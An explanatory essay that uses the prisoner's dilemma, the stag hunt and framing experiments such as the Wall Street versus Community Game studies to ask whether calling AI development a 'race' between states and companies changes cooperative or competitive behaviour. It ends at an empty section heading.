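# How the framing of goals and incentives shifts cooperative versus competitive AI strategy

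## What a social dilemma is, and what a frame can change in it

Politicians and executives often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race, above all between the United States and China, and researchers disagree about whether this does harm. When a reporter asked President Donald Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he answered that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it so "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk in AI, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes his claim as part of a wider effort by technology firms to spread the same story. Critics think the word "race" makes the danger worse. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018),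 in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, assessed the risks of the race narrative alongside those of an actual race. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that governments that act as if they were in a race may start one. Sceptics reply that words do not change payoffs, and that if a lead in AI is worth a great deal and falling behind is damaging, rivals will compete whatever anyone calls it.

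In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, that reply is right for one kind of player in one kind of game and wrong in others.

### Two games

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party has a temptation to act in a way that leaves all of them worse off if all do it. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a prosecutor invites two accomplices, in separate cells, to confess against each other. Its close relative, the stag hunt, comes from a passage in Rousseau: two hunters can bring down a stag only together, and either one can slip away to catch a hare alone. In both games each player chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, either to cooperate (stay silent, hunt the stag) or to defect (confess, chase the hare). A payoff is what a player gets from a given combination of choices, and these numbers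 will serve for both games:

| What happens | Payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 each | 5 each |
| One defects while the other cooperates | 5 to the lone defector | 3 to the lone defector |
| Both defect | 1 each | 2 each |
| One cooperates while the other defects | 0 to the lone cooperator | 0 to the lone cooperator |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other player cooperates, a player scores 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player scores 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting dominates cooperating, meaning it scores higher whatever the other player does, so two players who each reason correctly get 1 apiece when they could have had 3 by both cooperating.

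Defecting is still the better choice for a selfish player who is unsure what the other will do. Let *p* be the probability that the other cooperates. Cooperating then yields 3*p* points on average, and defecting yields 5*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + 4*p*. The advantage of defecting is therefore 1 + *p*, which is positive for every *p* and grows as the other becomes more likely to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument requires each player to know only their own payoffs. So for people who want only their own points and play only once, nothing they hear about the other player can change which choice is better, and the sceptical reply is correct.

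In the stag hunt cooperating is best if the other cooperates and defecting is best if the other defects. Both outcomes are stable, since neither player gains by changing course alone. Some game theorists prefer this game as a picture of hard cooperation for exactly that reason. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, they object that a true prisoner's dilemma has no cooperative outcome that selfish players could hold to, which makes it a problem without a solution. (Which of the two games the competition over AI resembles is a dispute of its own.)

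In a stag hunt, the better choice depends on *p*, the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 5*p*, and defecting has an expected payoff of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Cooperating is better when 5*p* > 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is greater than one half. This value of *p* is called the threshold belief. At 60 per cent, cooperating yields 3.0 and defecting 2.6. At 40 per cent, cooperating yields 2.0 and defecting 2.4, so defecting is better even though the payoffs for each outcome are the same.

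In any stag hunt, the threshold is the loss from trusting a defector divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from distrusting a cooperator. Here, someone who trusts a defector gets 0 instead of 2, and someone who distrusts a cooperator gets 3 instead of 5. Both losses are 2, so the threshold is one half. In the encyclopedia's example, a hunter gets 4 for a stag caught together, 3 for a hare whatever the other hunter does, and 0 for hunting stag alone. The losses are then 3 and 1, so a hunter needs to be three-quarters sure that the other will cooperate.

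### Frames, incentives and win conditions

A frame is a way of describing a choice that leaves its payoffs unchanged. The simplest kind is a label, which is the game's name. Experimenters have presented the same prisoner's dilemma to people as the Wall Street Game and as the Community Game. An incentive, by contrast, changes the payoffs. For example, a fine of 3 points for exploiting a cooperator cuts the lone defector's payoff from 5 to 2, which turns the prisoner's dilemma above into a stag hunt with a threshold of one half.

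A win condition is the stated rule for what counts as success, and it can be a frame or an incentive. It is an incentive if the organiser of the stag hunt announces a prize for whoever scores more than the other player and pays nothing for points. Only relative gain then counts, meaning how much more one party gets than the other. The difference is 0 if both cooperate or both defect, while a lone defector finishes 3 ahead of the cooperator. Defecting therefore dominates, and the players no longer face a dilemma, because joint cooperation offers them nothing that joint defection does not. The same is true of the prisoner's dilemma, where a lone defector finishes 5 ahead.

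Now suppose the organiser tells the players to beat each other but rewards their points exactly as before. Because the payoffs are the same, the win condition is only a frame, and it changes the behaviour only of players who adopt winning as their own goal.

Race framing describes AI development as a contest that one country or company will win and the others will lose, so it has a win condition of this sort. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticizes the US government for treating AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor. Whether that is a frame or an accurate description of the incentives depends on whether the first to arrive is really the only one rewarded. Arbel and Tokson say it is not, because rivals copy advances within months, so a lead in AI is valuable in the same way as a lead in any other competitive industry. They concede that self-improving AI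 might make a lead last, but they expect limits on hardware and electricity to let others catch up.

### How words could change conduct

According to *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), two explanations dominate the experimental literature: a frame changes people's preferences, or it changes their beliefs about what others will do. Outside the laboratory, a third explanation is that a frame changes what people think the payoffs are. Experimenters usually print the payoffs in the instructions, which mostly prevents this, but no one can specify the payoffs of AI that way.

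**What people want.** *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) argues that people's preferences depend on the wording of a choice as well as on who gets how much. A word like "community" might make a player feel bad about exploiting a partner. If that feeling is as bad as losing 3 points, it has the same effect as the fine, although no points are deducted. The lone defector's 5 points are then worth only 2 to this player, who will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if they think the other player is more likely than not to cooperate. If the feeling is only as bad as losing 2 points or less, it gives the player no reason to cooperate, because defecting is at least as good even when they are certain the other will cooperate.

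A larger change is for a player to care about the total that both players earn. That player will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma whatever they expect the other to do, because cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the other defects. Oddly, the same player still needs some confidence in the stag hunt, where the chance that the other cooperates must be above one in eight, because hunting stag alone adds nothing to the total.

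Words can also discourage cooperation. If talk of winning leads a stag hunter to value each point of lead over the other player as much as a third of a point of their own payoff, the threshold for cooperating rises from one half to three-quarters. If they value a point of lead at two-thirds of a point or more, cooperating doesn't pay, whatever they believe the other player will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player already defects, so valuing a lead only adds a second reason to do so.

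**What people expect of others.** A frame can change *p*, the probability a player assigns to the other cooperating, without changing what the player wants. *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Strategic Choice* (Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt, 2006) illustrates this with a thought experiment. Two players in a stag hunt get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if both defect, and the game is called either "let's get 7" or "let's get 9". Players might well both defect under the first name and both cooperate under the second, because each expects the other to follow the name. The second name would have to make them very confident of each other's cooperation. A lone cooperator gets 0 and a lone defector gets 8, so cooperating is the better choice only if *p* is above 7/8.

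The same shift in expectations doesn't affect a selfish player in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is better at every *p*. It does affect a conditional cooperator, someone who cooperates if they expect the other player to. Ockenfels and Schier (2019) observe in *Games as frames* that with such players the prisoner's dilemma can have two stable outcomes, which makes it much like a stag hunt. The player who minds exploitation as much as losing 3 points is a conditional cooperator, whose threshold for cooperating is one half in the prisoner's dilemma and two in seven in the stag hunt. So if a label changes conduct in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma purely through expectations, some of the players must already have wanted something besides their own points.

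These two routes are hard to tell apart. *The power of moral words* (2019) describes one approach, which is to study choices in which the other person has no move. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. The divider has no conduct to form expectations about, so any effect of wording should come from a change in what the divider wants. But Dufwenberg and colleagues had already found a gap in that reasoning, which is that some people dislike giving less than the recipient is hoping for. The divider may suppose that the recipient hopes for half if the game is called "let's split a grand", but only for small change if it is called "the German tipping game". The second name can then lead to a smaller gift by changing what the divider believes, even though the recipient can do nothing.

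**What people think the payoffs are.** "Whoever wins AI wins" is a claim about the size of the prize, and a listener who believes it will see a different game. Suppose a player in the earlier stag hunt comes to think that a lone defector gets 8 instead of 3. Since 8 is more than the 5 for cooperating together, this player now believes they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if they are selfish, no assurance about the rival will persuade them to cooperate.

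Fear has a different effect. Suppose the person leaves the prize at 3 but decides that cooperating alone would be a disaster, worth −10 instead of 0. They still see a stag hunt, but they would now lose 12 by trusting wrongly and still only 2 by distrusting wrongly, so the confidence they need in the rival's cooperation rises to 12/14, about 86 per cent. Inspections or other proof of the rival's good faith could in principle provide that confidence, but they would not lead someone who believes the prize is 8 to cooperate. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* applies this reasoning to China's leaders, arguing that if they accepted that falling behind in AI means permanent subjugation, their logical response would be to catch up or, failing that, to stop AI development altogether.

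A frame can also encourage cooperation by changing what a side believes about the payoffs. If one side in a prisoner's dilemma becomes convinced that a lone defector gets 2 rather than 5, it will believe it is in a stag hunt. Arbel and Tokson attempt roughly this when they argue that the prize is smaller and shorter-lived than policymakers suppose.

A description of the payoffs may be true, and then its effect comes from information rather than wording. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, writes that whether AI looks like a race depends on whether one expects a weapon more important than nuclear arms, and on whether one thinks the United States and China are in an existential struggle or a long contest for advantage. That comes close to the sceptical reply, since it makes the stakes decide the matter. But nobody can observe the stakes yet, and people who have to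 guess at them can be swayed by how they are described. The conduct of rivals is a poor guide too. *AI as a Trojan horse race*, a post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, pictures several cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each anxious to get one in before its enemies do, with no one sure whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A city learns little about what is inside from seeing others haul theirs in.

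The sceptical reply also assumes that talk leaves the payoffs unchanged, but between states it may change them. Faster investment by one country can look like aggression to the other, which then invests faster itself. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look like threats to another and both end up less safe. Arbel and Tokson contend that the race metaphor creates such a dilemma. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes essays from Cambridge University's AI & Geopolitics Project, which argue that the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, likewise warns that the narrative makes speed the priority and feeds mistrust between the two governments.

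In the stag hunt, the word first lowers *p*. Each side then builds things that make it more dangerous for the other to cooperate alone, which raises the threshold. Dropping the word would then not bring back the old game, because the payoffs have changed. The argument depends on the first step, that a word by itself can lower *p*, which experimenters can test by giving the same game two names.

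## The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

*The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004) reports the best-known experiment of that kind. In it, 48 male American college students played seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with the same partner throughout. Some were told they were playing the Wall Street Game and others the Community Game, and the instructions were otherwise neutral. People who knew the players had nominated them according to how likely they seemed to cooperate, so that the experimenters could test whether a player's reputation or the name of the game better predicted his behavior.

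The game's name predicted players' choices far better than their reputations, which did not distinguish those who cooperated from those who defected. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, which reviews such experiments, reports that average cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher in the Community Game than in the Wall Street Game. In a 1996 account of an early version, Ross and Ward wrote that the Community players cooperated more than twice as much. Together, these figures would put the Wall Street rate below about 35 per cent. The name made a difference even in the first round, before players had seen what their partners would do.

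The experimenters then repeated the game with 40 Israeli pilot trainees, calling it either the Bursa Game (after the stock exchange) or the Kommuna Game (after the commune). Cooperation was again significantly higher under the communal name. This time they also asked people to predict the first round. The trainees expected more cooperation in the Kommuna Game, but their flight instructors expected no difference. Another group of American students, who only imagined the game, also underestimated how much the name would matter.

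In these two experiments, the game's name changed how people played, although people who are not playing commonly think a name can hardly affect anyone's conduct. Why the name worked is a harder question. It may have changed what players wanted or what they expected of each other, and these two effects call for different remedies.

### One choice instead of seven

Because players faced the same partner for seven rounds, it is hard to tell why the game's name affected cooperation. Even a selfish player may cooperate early to keep the partner cooperating for a few more rounds, so the name could have worked by changing what players expected in later rounds. Trainees who expected their partner to cooperate in the first round were more likely than others to cooperate themselves in the Kommuna Game, but not in the Bursa Game. In a single-round game, this difference would suggest that the name had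 changed what the trainees wanted, since the same expectation led to different behavior, but over seven rounds it might only reflect what they expected to happen later.

In *Social Framing Effects*, Ellingsen, Johannesson, Mollerstrom and Munkhammar (2012) had first-year economics students at two institutions in Stockholm each choose once, for money, with an anonymous partner in another room. Each player earned 50 Swedish kronor (a little under seven dollars) if both cooperated and 20 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator 5. The instructions labeled the options A and B, and the groups differed only in the name of the game, which was the Stock Market Game for some and the Community Game for others.

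The cooperation rate was 26.4 per cent under the stock-market name and 44.9 per cent under the community name. The comparison included about 228 students, far more than the 48 in the American experiment, and the gap was about half as large as the American one. The gap between the names appeared at both institutions, though students at the Stockholm School of Economics, a highly selective business school, cooperated less under both names (21 and 35 per cent) than those at Södertörn University College (33 and 53 per cent).

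The name might work by changing what people want, for instance by making them care more about the other player's money. In this game, cooperating with a cooperator costs a player 30 kronor and gives the partner 45, while cooperating with a defector costs 15 and gives the partner 60. Anyone who values the partner's krona at more than two-thirds of their own will therefore cooperate whatever the partner does, and anyone who values it at less than a quarter will defect either way. If the word "community" pushes some people above two-thirds, cooperation rises, and it should rise just as much when the partner does not choose a move.

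The experimenters tested this with the other 220 students. Each chose as before, but was paired with a recipient who made no decision and did not know what the game was. A computer chose for the recipient, cooperating as often as live players had under the same name. The students knew this rule but not the actual rate. The name had almost no effect, with 26.8 per cent cooperating under the stock-market name and 28.7 per cent under the community name.

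The team first guessed that people cooperate in a Community Game to look good, which is pointless when the recipient knows nothing. In 2008 they reran the passive version with 137 new students at the business school, this time telling the recipient what the game was and what the deciding student had chosen. If wanting to look good were the cause, the gap should have returned, but the community name produced slightly less cooperation than the stock-market name.

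That left expectations, which, as the previous section explained, can matter in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma only to people who want something besides their own points. Mollerstrom and her co-authors proposed a player who values a decent partner's krona as much as their own but gives no weight to a selfish partner's. To this player, joint cooperation is worth 100 (50 for each), exploiting a cooperator is worth 85, joint defection 20, and cooperating alone 5. The player loses 15 by wrongly distrusting a cooperator and the same by wrongly trusting a defector. They are therefore in a stag hunt, and do better to cooperate when they think their partner is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. If a friendly name for the game raises that estimate from 40 to 60 per cent, the player's choice will change even though what they care about has not.

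This no longer holds when a computer makes the move, because the move is no evidence about the person who receives the money. Some of the benefit of cooperating now goes to people who would have defected given the choice, and some of the harm of defecting falls on people who would have cooperated. The same player's threshold rises from one half to more than four-fifths, and the game's name is unlikely to make a player that confident.

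The explanation fits the results, but the team chose it partly for that reason. Simpler kinds of conditional cooperator, such as someone who dislikes finishing far ahead of a partner, care only about the partner's move, so they should have responded to the name in the computer version too. Those simpler accounts could still be right, but only if students expected less cooperation from the computer than from live players, even though the rule guaranteed the same rate. That is possible, since nobody asked them what they expected.

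### Taking turns

A cleaner test came in 2009, when 272 students at the business school played the same game in turns. Second movers stated what they would do if the first mover cooperated and what they would do if the first mover defected, so they did not have to guess their partner's move. If the name changes only expectations, it should not affect second movers' choices. If it changes what people want, second movers in the Community Game should be more willing to repay cooperation with cooperation.

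Second movers returned cooperation at practically the same rate under both names, and their mix of strategies, from always cooperating to always defecting, was also practically the same. First movers cooperated at about the same rate under both names too. They had to guess whether their partner would repay them, so they evidently did not expect the name to change how their partner would respond. On this reading, a name helps two people who must choose at the same moment, and who would each cooperate if the other did, to settle on the same choice, rather than persuading them that they have met nicer people.

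With only about 68 second movers under each name, the experiment had roughly an even chance of missing a true difference of 14 points, which is the difference the name had made at the same school in the first experiment. The vanity experiment, with 137 students, leaves the same doubt. The team also compared experiments from different years, and it concedes that the financial crisis in between might have changed what "stock market" meant to students, since after months of public anger at greedy bankers the name may no longer have felt like permission to be selfish. The team asked for a single experiment that would vary both the name and the order of moves, which would settle the point.

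In *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects in the public goods game*, Eriksson and Strimling (2014) suggest another way to read the result. They propose that a label works by reminding people of a familiar kind of situation, with its own habits and expectations. Taking turns may look less like working together, so the word "community" no longer fits and loses its effect. They offer this as speculation, but if it is right, the vanishing effect is weaker evidence about people's wants and expectations than it seems.

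### Measuring wants and expectations in the same people

In the experiment that accompanies their review, Bernold, Gsottbauer, Ackermann and Murphy recruited 188 people in Zurich and gave the session one of four names (Community Game, Wall Street Game, Environment Game, or just Game). They directly measured what each person wanted and expected, as well as what they did.

To measure what participants wanted, the researchers had them make fifteen choices about dividing money between themselves and a stranger. These choices give a score for how much weight a person puts on someone else's outcome. The score was almost the same whatever the game was called, which is good evidence that a label doesn't make people generally kinder or greedier.

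The participants then played a public goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma for more than two players. Each member of a group of four received 20 points and could put any number of them into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it equally, so a player got back only 0.4 points for each point they gave. A selfish player gives nothing, but if all four give everything, each ends with 32 points, compared with 20 if nobody gives.

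The name had no apparent effect when the game was played once. Average contributions were 10.5 points under the neutral name, 11.2 in the Community Game, 11.5 in the Wall Street Game and 11.9 in the Environment Game, and players' reported expectations were similarly close. In a further task, each player stated how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others, so they didn't have to guess what the others would do. Here the Wall Street players were, if anything, slightly more generous than the Community players.

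An earlier draft, *Social framing and cooperation* (Bernold, Gsottbauer and colleagues, 2014), even found that Wall Street players expected more from the others than Community players did, 11.7 points against 10.6. The published version restored ten players whom the draft had excluded for inconsistent answers and used a different test, and the difference was no longer significant. Because the result depends on ten people and the choice of test, it is weak evidence either way.

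The names did affect contributions when the game was repeated. Over ten further rounds, with new groups in each, contributions averaged 11.2 points in the Community Game, 8.3 under the neutral name and 7.4 in the Wall Street Game. First-round contributions were similar under all three names. Contributions usually decline in later rounds of such games, but the size of the decline differed by name. It was largest in the Wall Street Game, where contributions fell from 10.5 points to 4.6 and players' expectations fell too.

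Most of the gap came from people whose earlier choices had shown concern for others. Their contributions fell from 76 to 67 per cent of their points over the Community Game, and from 49 to 29 per cent over the Wall Street Game. More selfish players gave less and less whatever the name. The four authors suggest that the community name encouraged kind people to act on what they already wanted, rather than making anyone kinder, and that the Wall Street name led kind people to set those wishes aside. In the one-shot game, too, the score for concern about others correlated more strongly with contributions in the Community Game (0.64) than in the Wall Street Game (0.21). Players' expectations also predicted their behaviour less well under the Wall Street name than under the other three.

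This doesn't fit neatly with the Stockholm account, which explains the effect entirely through fixed preferences and shifting expectations. In Zurich, preferences stayed fixed, but how far people acted on them seems to have depended on the game's name. Similarly, among the Israeli trainees, expecting cooperation was associated with cooperating under the communal name but not under the financial one.

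The Zurich evidence for this is weaker than its p-values suggest. Groups re-formed every round from the same people, so one disappointing group could discourage everyone in the session. The authors note that only a whole session counts as an independent observation, and they ran two sessions per name. Comparing two sessions with two cannot produce the p-value of 0.001 they report for the Community and Wall Street games, so the test must have treated the players as independent. Some of the difference may reflect which sessions happened to start badly.

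### The replication record

Before the Wall Street Game, Eiser and Bhavnani (1974) found that people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma described as an international negotiation than in one described as a business deal. Results since 2004 are mixed and depend a good deal on which conditions the experimenters compared.

Three later teams compared a community name with a financial one. Columbus, Münich and Gerpott (2020) and De Haan and Van Veldhuizen (2015) used a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and Brandts and Schwieren (2009) used a public goods game. Rege and Telle (2004) and Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2011) compared a community name with neutral wording. Engel and Rand (2014) and Tsikas (2018) also had a neutral control, but they tested the words "contribution" and "tax avoidance". Eriksson and Strimling compared a Teamwork Game with a Paying Taxes Game.

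| Experiment | Game | Names compared | Players | Difference in cooperation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Name of the Game* | Prisoner's dilemma, 7 rounds | Community, Wall Street | 48 | +34.6 |
| Mollerstrom and co-authors | Prisoner's dilemma | Community, Stock Market | 228 | +18.5 |
| Columbus and co-authors | Prisoner's dilemma | Community, Stock Exchange | 204 | +10.7 |
| De Haan and Van Veldhuizen | Prisoner's dilemma | Community, Banker | 52 | −8.9 |
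| Brandts and Schwieren | Public goods | Community, Stock Exchange | 93 | −0.5 |
| Eriksson and Strimling | Public goods | Teamwork, Paying Taxes | 168 | +8.7 |
| Rege and Telle | Public goods | Community, neutral | 40 | +20.7 |
| Dufwenberg and co-authors | Public goods | Community, neutral | 117 | Negative, not significant |
| Engel and Rand | Prisoner's dilemma | Contribution, neutral | 204 | Positive, not significant |
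| Tsikas | Public goods | Tax Avoidance, neutral | 95 | −2 |

The figures come from the Zurich review, except for the sample sizes of the Stockholm experiment and of Eriksson and Strimling. The review lists these as 448 and 528, which include players who were not part of the comparison. It also lists a 1993 manuscript by Samuels and Ross, which is probably an early report of the 2004 experiment, since those results were circulating by the early 1990s.

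In the three one-shot prisoner's dilemmas that compared a community name with a financial one, cooperation averaged about 12 percentage points higher under the community name, weighted by number of players. This crude average takes each result at face value, and journals are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect, so the true effect is probably smaller. Even 12 points is only about a third of the gap that made the Wall Street Game famous.

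Several of the entries that look like failures are too inconclusive to count as null results or confirmations. Rege and Telle's 20.7-point difference narrowly missed statistical significance because the study had only 40 players. De Haan and Van Veldhuizen's reversal rests on 52 players, too few to tell a 9-point drop from chance. Eriksson and Strimling's paid game also just missed significance, with average contributions of 58.6 units out of 100 under the teamwork name and 49.9 under the tax name. In an earlier version with 90 people and imaginary money, the gap was 16 units and clearly significant.

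Neutral controls raise a different problem, because players interpret an unlabeled game for themselves. Eriksson and Strimling gave some participants the public goods game without a label and asked whether it reminded them of teamwork. Between 76 and 80 per cent said that it did, and those people gave more than the rest, 56.6 units against 48.5 when the question came after the decision and 52.7 against 39.1 when it came before. If most people already see a neutral game as teamwork, a cooperative label can add little, which may be why experiments with a neutral control so often find no effect. It also suggests that a competitive label could have more effect than a cooperative one, by displacing the cooperative interpretation people would otherwise have.

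Eriksson and Strimling also showed that the influence runs in the other direction, so that information about how others behave can frame a situation, as a label can. They told some participants that people in such experiments commonly put all their money in the pot, and told others that people commonly put in none. In the first group, 79 per cent saw the game as teamwork, compared with 63 per cent in the second. With real money at stake, the first group gave 62 units and the second gave 48, and about a quarter of that difference was explained by the teamwork association.

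Some of the reversals are probably not due to chance. Dufwenberg and his co-authors ran their experiment in Switzerland and Germany, and the community wording raised contributions in the Swiss sample but lowered them in the German one. As Eriksson and Strimling recount, the likely reason is that the German word *Gemeinschaft* has, for historical reasons, warm associations in Switzerland and bad ones in Germany.

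*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), which is not in the Zurich review, found the opposite of the usual effect. In a repeated game in which some players moved before others, average contributions were significantly higher under the Wall Street name than under the community name. The effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for what players expected of each other and what they thought others expected of them. This supports the view that names affect what players do by changing their expectations, but the support is weaker than it looks. People asked about others tend to infer the answer from what they have just chosen themselves, so stated expectations can be a result of those choices as well as a cause.

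The players' gender may matter too. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2013), in *Gender differences in social framing effects*, found that women in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma were highly sensitive to the game's name and that men were not. But the 48 students who produced the largest effect on record, in a repeated game, were all men. Either repeating the game changes how men respond to the name, or one of the two findings is partly due to chance.

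### When the other side has no move

If a game's name affects behavior mainly by changing what players expect each other to do, it should have little effect when there is no other player's choice to predict, as in the dictator game. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2019) tested this in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*. They varied the wording of the choices rather than the name of the game, comparing "give" and "take" versions of the same decision.

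A game can be presented as giving or as taking without changing its outcomes. In the giving version, each of two players holds 10 points and may pass them to the other, who receives double. If both pass, each ends with 20. If neither does, each keeps 10, and a player who keeps while the other passes ends with 30. In the taking version, each player starts with 20 points and may take the other's, but points lose half their value when taken. If neither takes, each ends with 20. If both take, each ends with 10, and a lone taker ends with 30.

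The wording changed both what people did in the prisoner's dilemma and what they expected of the other player, but it made no difference in the dictator game. Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011) had already varied labels in the dictator game in *Do People Care about Social Context*, and also found that the labels barely affected how people divided the money.

These results favour the explanation that labels work by changing expectations, and they are stronger than they first appear. As the previous section noted, wording could affect even a dictator, who may give less after hearing a name that suggests the recipient hopes for little. This could have happened in these experiments, but it seems not to have mattered much. *The power of moral words* did find an effect in a dictator game, but with verbs as loaded as "steal" and "donate", which are stronger than a label such as "Community Game".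 Strong moral language may be able to change what people want, or at least what they can do without feeling bad about it, in a way that a title cannot.

The experiments make the first step of the critics' argument about the word "race" plausible, but they don't show how large the effect is. A name can make strangers expect less cooperation from each other, enough to change what some of them do. But the players in Stockholm gave up only about four dollars by repaying a cooperator, and nobody in any of these games answered to voters or had analysts studying the other side. The German result is also a reason not to assume that a word affects everyone the same way, and one government may hear "race" as a threat while another hears a call for investment.

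The name's effect may also depend on what players can see of each other, though the evidence conflicts. In Stockholm the name made no detectable difference to second movers, who could base their choice on the first mover's. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* some players also moved before others, but the name did change average contributions. When the Zurich players saw only how a changing set of strangers had behaved, the gap between the names widened with every few rounds. Rival governments and companies fall between these cases, because they can see which models the others release but much less of what the others are training or planning. If the Stockholm result holds, a word like "race" could have the most effect on those hidden choices.

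## Being told to win, and acting for a group

Telling people what to aim for changes their behaviour far more than renaming the game does. In *Trust and suspicion* (1958), Morton Deutsch described a one-shot prisoner's dilemma played under three sets of instructions. When players were told to consider the other player's welfare as well as their own, 89 per cent cooperated. The rate was 36 per cent among those told to do as well as they could for themselves and ignore how the other did, and 13 per cent among those told to do as well as they could for themselves and also better than the other. Deutsch found the same pattern when pairs played ten rounds, and he published a further account in 1960.

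The gap between the caring and the competitive players was 76 points, compared with about 12 points between community and financial names in comparable one-shot games.

Part of that gap comes from the payoffs Deutsch chose. Each player won 9 imaginary dollars if both cooperated and lost 9 if both defected, while a lone defector won 10 and the lone cooperator lost 10. Cooperating cost a player 1 dollar, whatever the other did, and left the other 19 dollars better off. Anyone who valued the other's dollar at more than a nineteenth of their own would do better to cooperate, even without trusting the other player. Players who wanted to come out ahead had an equally clear reason to defect, because a lone defector finished 20 dollars ahead of the other player.

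The instructions also told each player that the other felt the same way. A player told to win therefore expected the other player to try to win too, so the experiment changed players' goals and their expectations at the same time.

When Deutsch let players send each other messages before choosing, cooperation rose to 71 per cent among those told to look after themselves and to 29 per cent among those told to win. When he let them change their minds after both had announced a choice, the figures were 77 and 36 per cent. Messages should not sway a player who cares only about finishing ahead, since no promise makes cooperating the better choice. Some of the players told to win must also have cared about the money, as their instructions invited them to, or must not have fully adopted the goal of winning.

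The players were doing what an experimenter had just asked them to do, with nothing real at stake. The figures are therefore good evidence of how people behave once they have a goal, but poor evidence of how easily a speech or slogan could give them one.

The basic result holds up. Kanouse and Wiest (1967) told some players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma to cooperate as a team and others to consider only their own welfare. In the first group 63 per cent cooperated, compared with 37 per cent in the second, which is close to Deutsch's 36 per cent.

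By then experimenters were taking care to keep such cues out. In *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation* (1967), Keiffer and Deutsch avoided the words "game", "play", "opponent" and "partner". They told people that their objective was to make as much money as they could, adding, "We don't care how you go about it." Telling people to maximise their own earnings is a sensible way to make experiments comparable, but it also gives them a win condition, and it matches one of Deutsch's three conditions, the one with 36 per cent cooperation.

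Research on negotiation points the same way, with a qualification. *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (2000) pooled 28 studies that compared negotiators who cared about the other side's outcome with negotiators who cared only about their own. The first group was less contentious, solved more problems jointly and reached better joint outcomes, but only when its members were also reluctant to concede. Those who conceded easily did not gain, presumably because they settled before either side had looked for a better deal. Deutsch's theory of cooperation had predicted a benefit whether or not negotiators were reluctant to concede. The review also concluded that a motive supplied by instructions or incentives affects behaviour much as a lasting personal trait does, which slightly eases the worry about obedience.

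### Seeing the rival's score

Players can also adopt the goal of winning without anyone suggesting it. Messick and Thorngate (1967), in *Relative Gain Maximization in Experimental Games*, used a game in which a player who defects gives up points and can gain only a lead over the other player. Players in some pairs saw only their own running total, while players in other pairs saw both totals. Those who saw both tried to widen the difference between the two scores.

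Everyone had the same payoffs, game name and instructions, so differences in incentives or wording don't explain the result. Adding a second number to the scoreboard was enough to make players compete over it. McClintock and McNeel (1966) had found a similar effect among Belgian students playing for small rewards. Larger rewards increased cooperation, but students who could see the other player's score still defected often.

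The numbers people see can affect how much they cooperate. Rapoport and Chammah (1965) had pairs play a prisoner's dilemma with the table of payoffs either displayed or hidden. They expected more cooperation when the table was hidden, but found less. The table lets both players see that they would gain by cooperating, whereas a running score draws attention to who is ahead. AI companies watch each other's benchmark results closely, while the joint payoffs of caution are much harder to tabulate, so their situation is closer to that of the players with a running score. No experiment has tested that comparison.

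An older result looks more striking but is weaker evidence. In 1960, J. Sayer Minas, Alvin Scodel and their colleagues ran a game in which two cooperators got 4 points each, two defectors got nothing, and a lone defector got 3 while the cooperator got 1. Cooperating earns more points whatever the other player does, so a player who wants points has no reason to defect. Yet at least one of the two players defected in 72 per cent of plays. *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* (2026) takes this as early evidence that people care about relative gain, since some players accepted 3 points instead of 4 to finish two ahead.

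That essay concedes that some players may have misunderstood the game, because laboratories at the time did not routinely check comprehension. This possibility deserves more weight than it gets. If every player had chosen by tossing a coin, at least one of the two would have defected in 75 per cent of plays, close to the 72 per cent observed. The original experimenters believed that players systematically wanted to maximise the difference between their scores, and they had evidence from other games, but the 72 per cent figure alone is not enough to distinguish rivalry from confusion. Messick and Thorngate's comparison avoids this problem, because confused players should have been about as common when one score was displayed as when two were.

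Some evidence also suggests that the wish to win fades when the stakes are real. Gallo and McClintock (1965) described a game in which two players run haulage firms that must share a road. With imaginary money, 2 of 16 pairs made a profit. With real money, in amounts that were substantial for students, 14 of 16 did. Later experiments found a less consistent relation between the size of the reward and cooperation. Still, sceptics about the effect of race talk can argue from this result that people indulge a taste for winning when little is at stake. But the students could count the money they stood to lose by fighting, whereas nobody can work out the corresponding sum for AI.

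### What a wish to win does to a stag hunt

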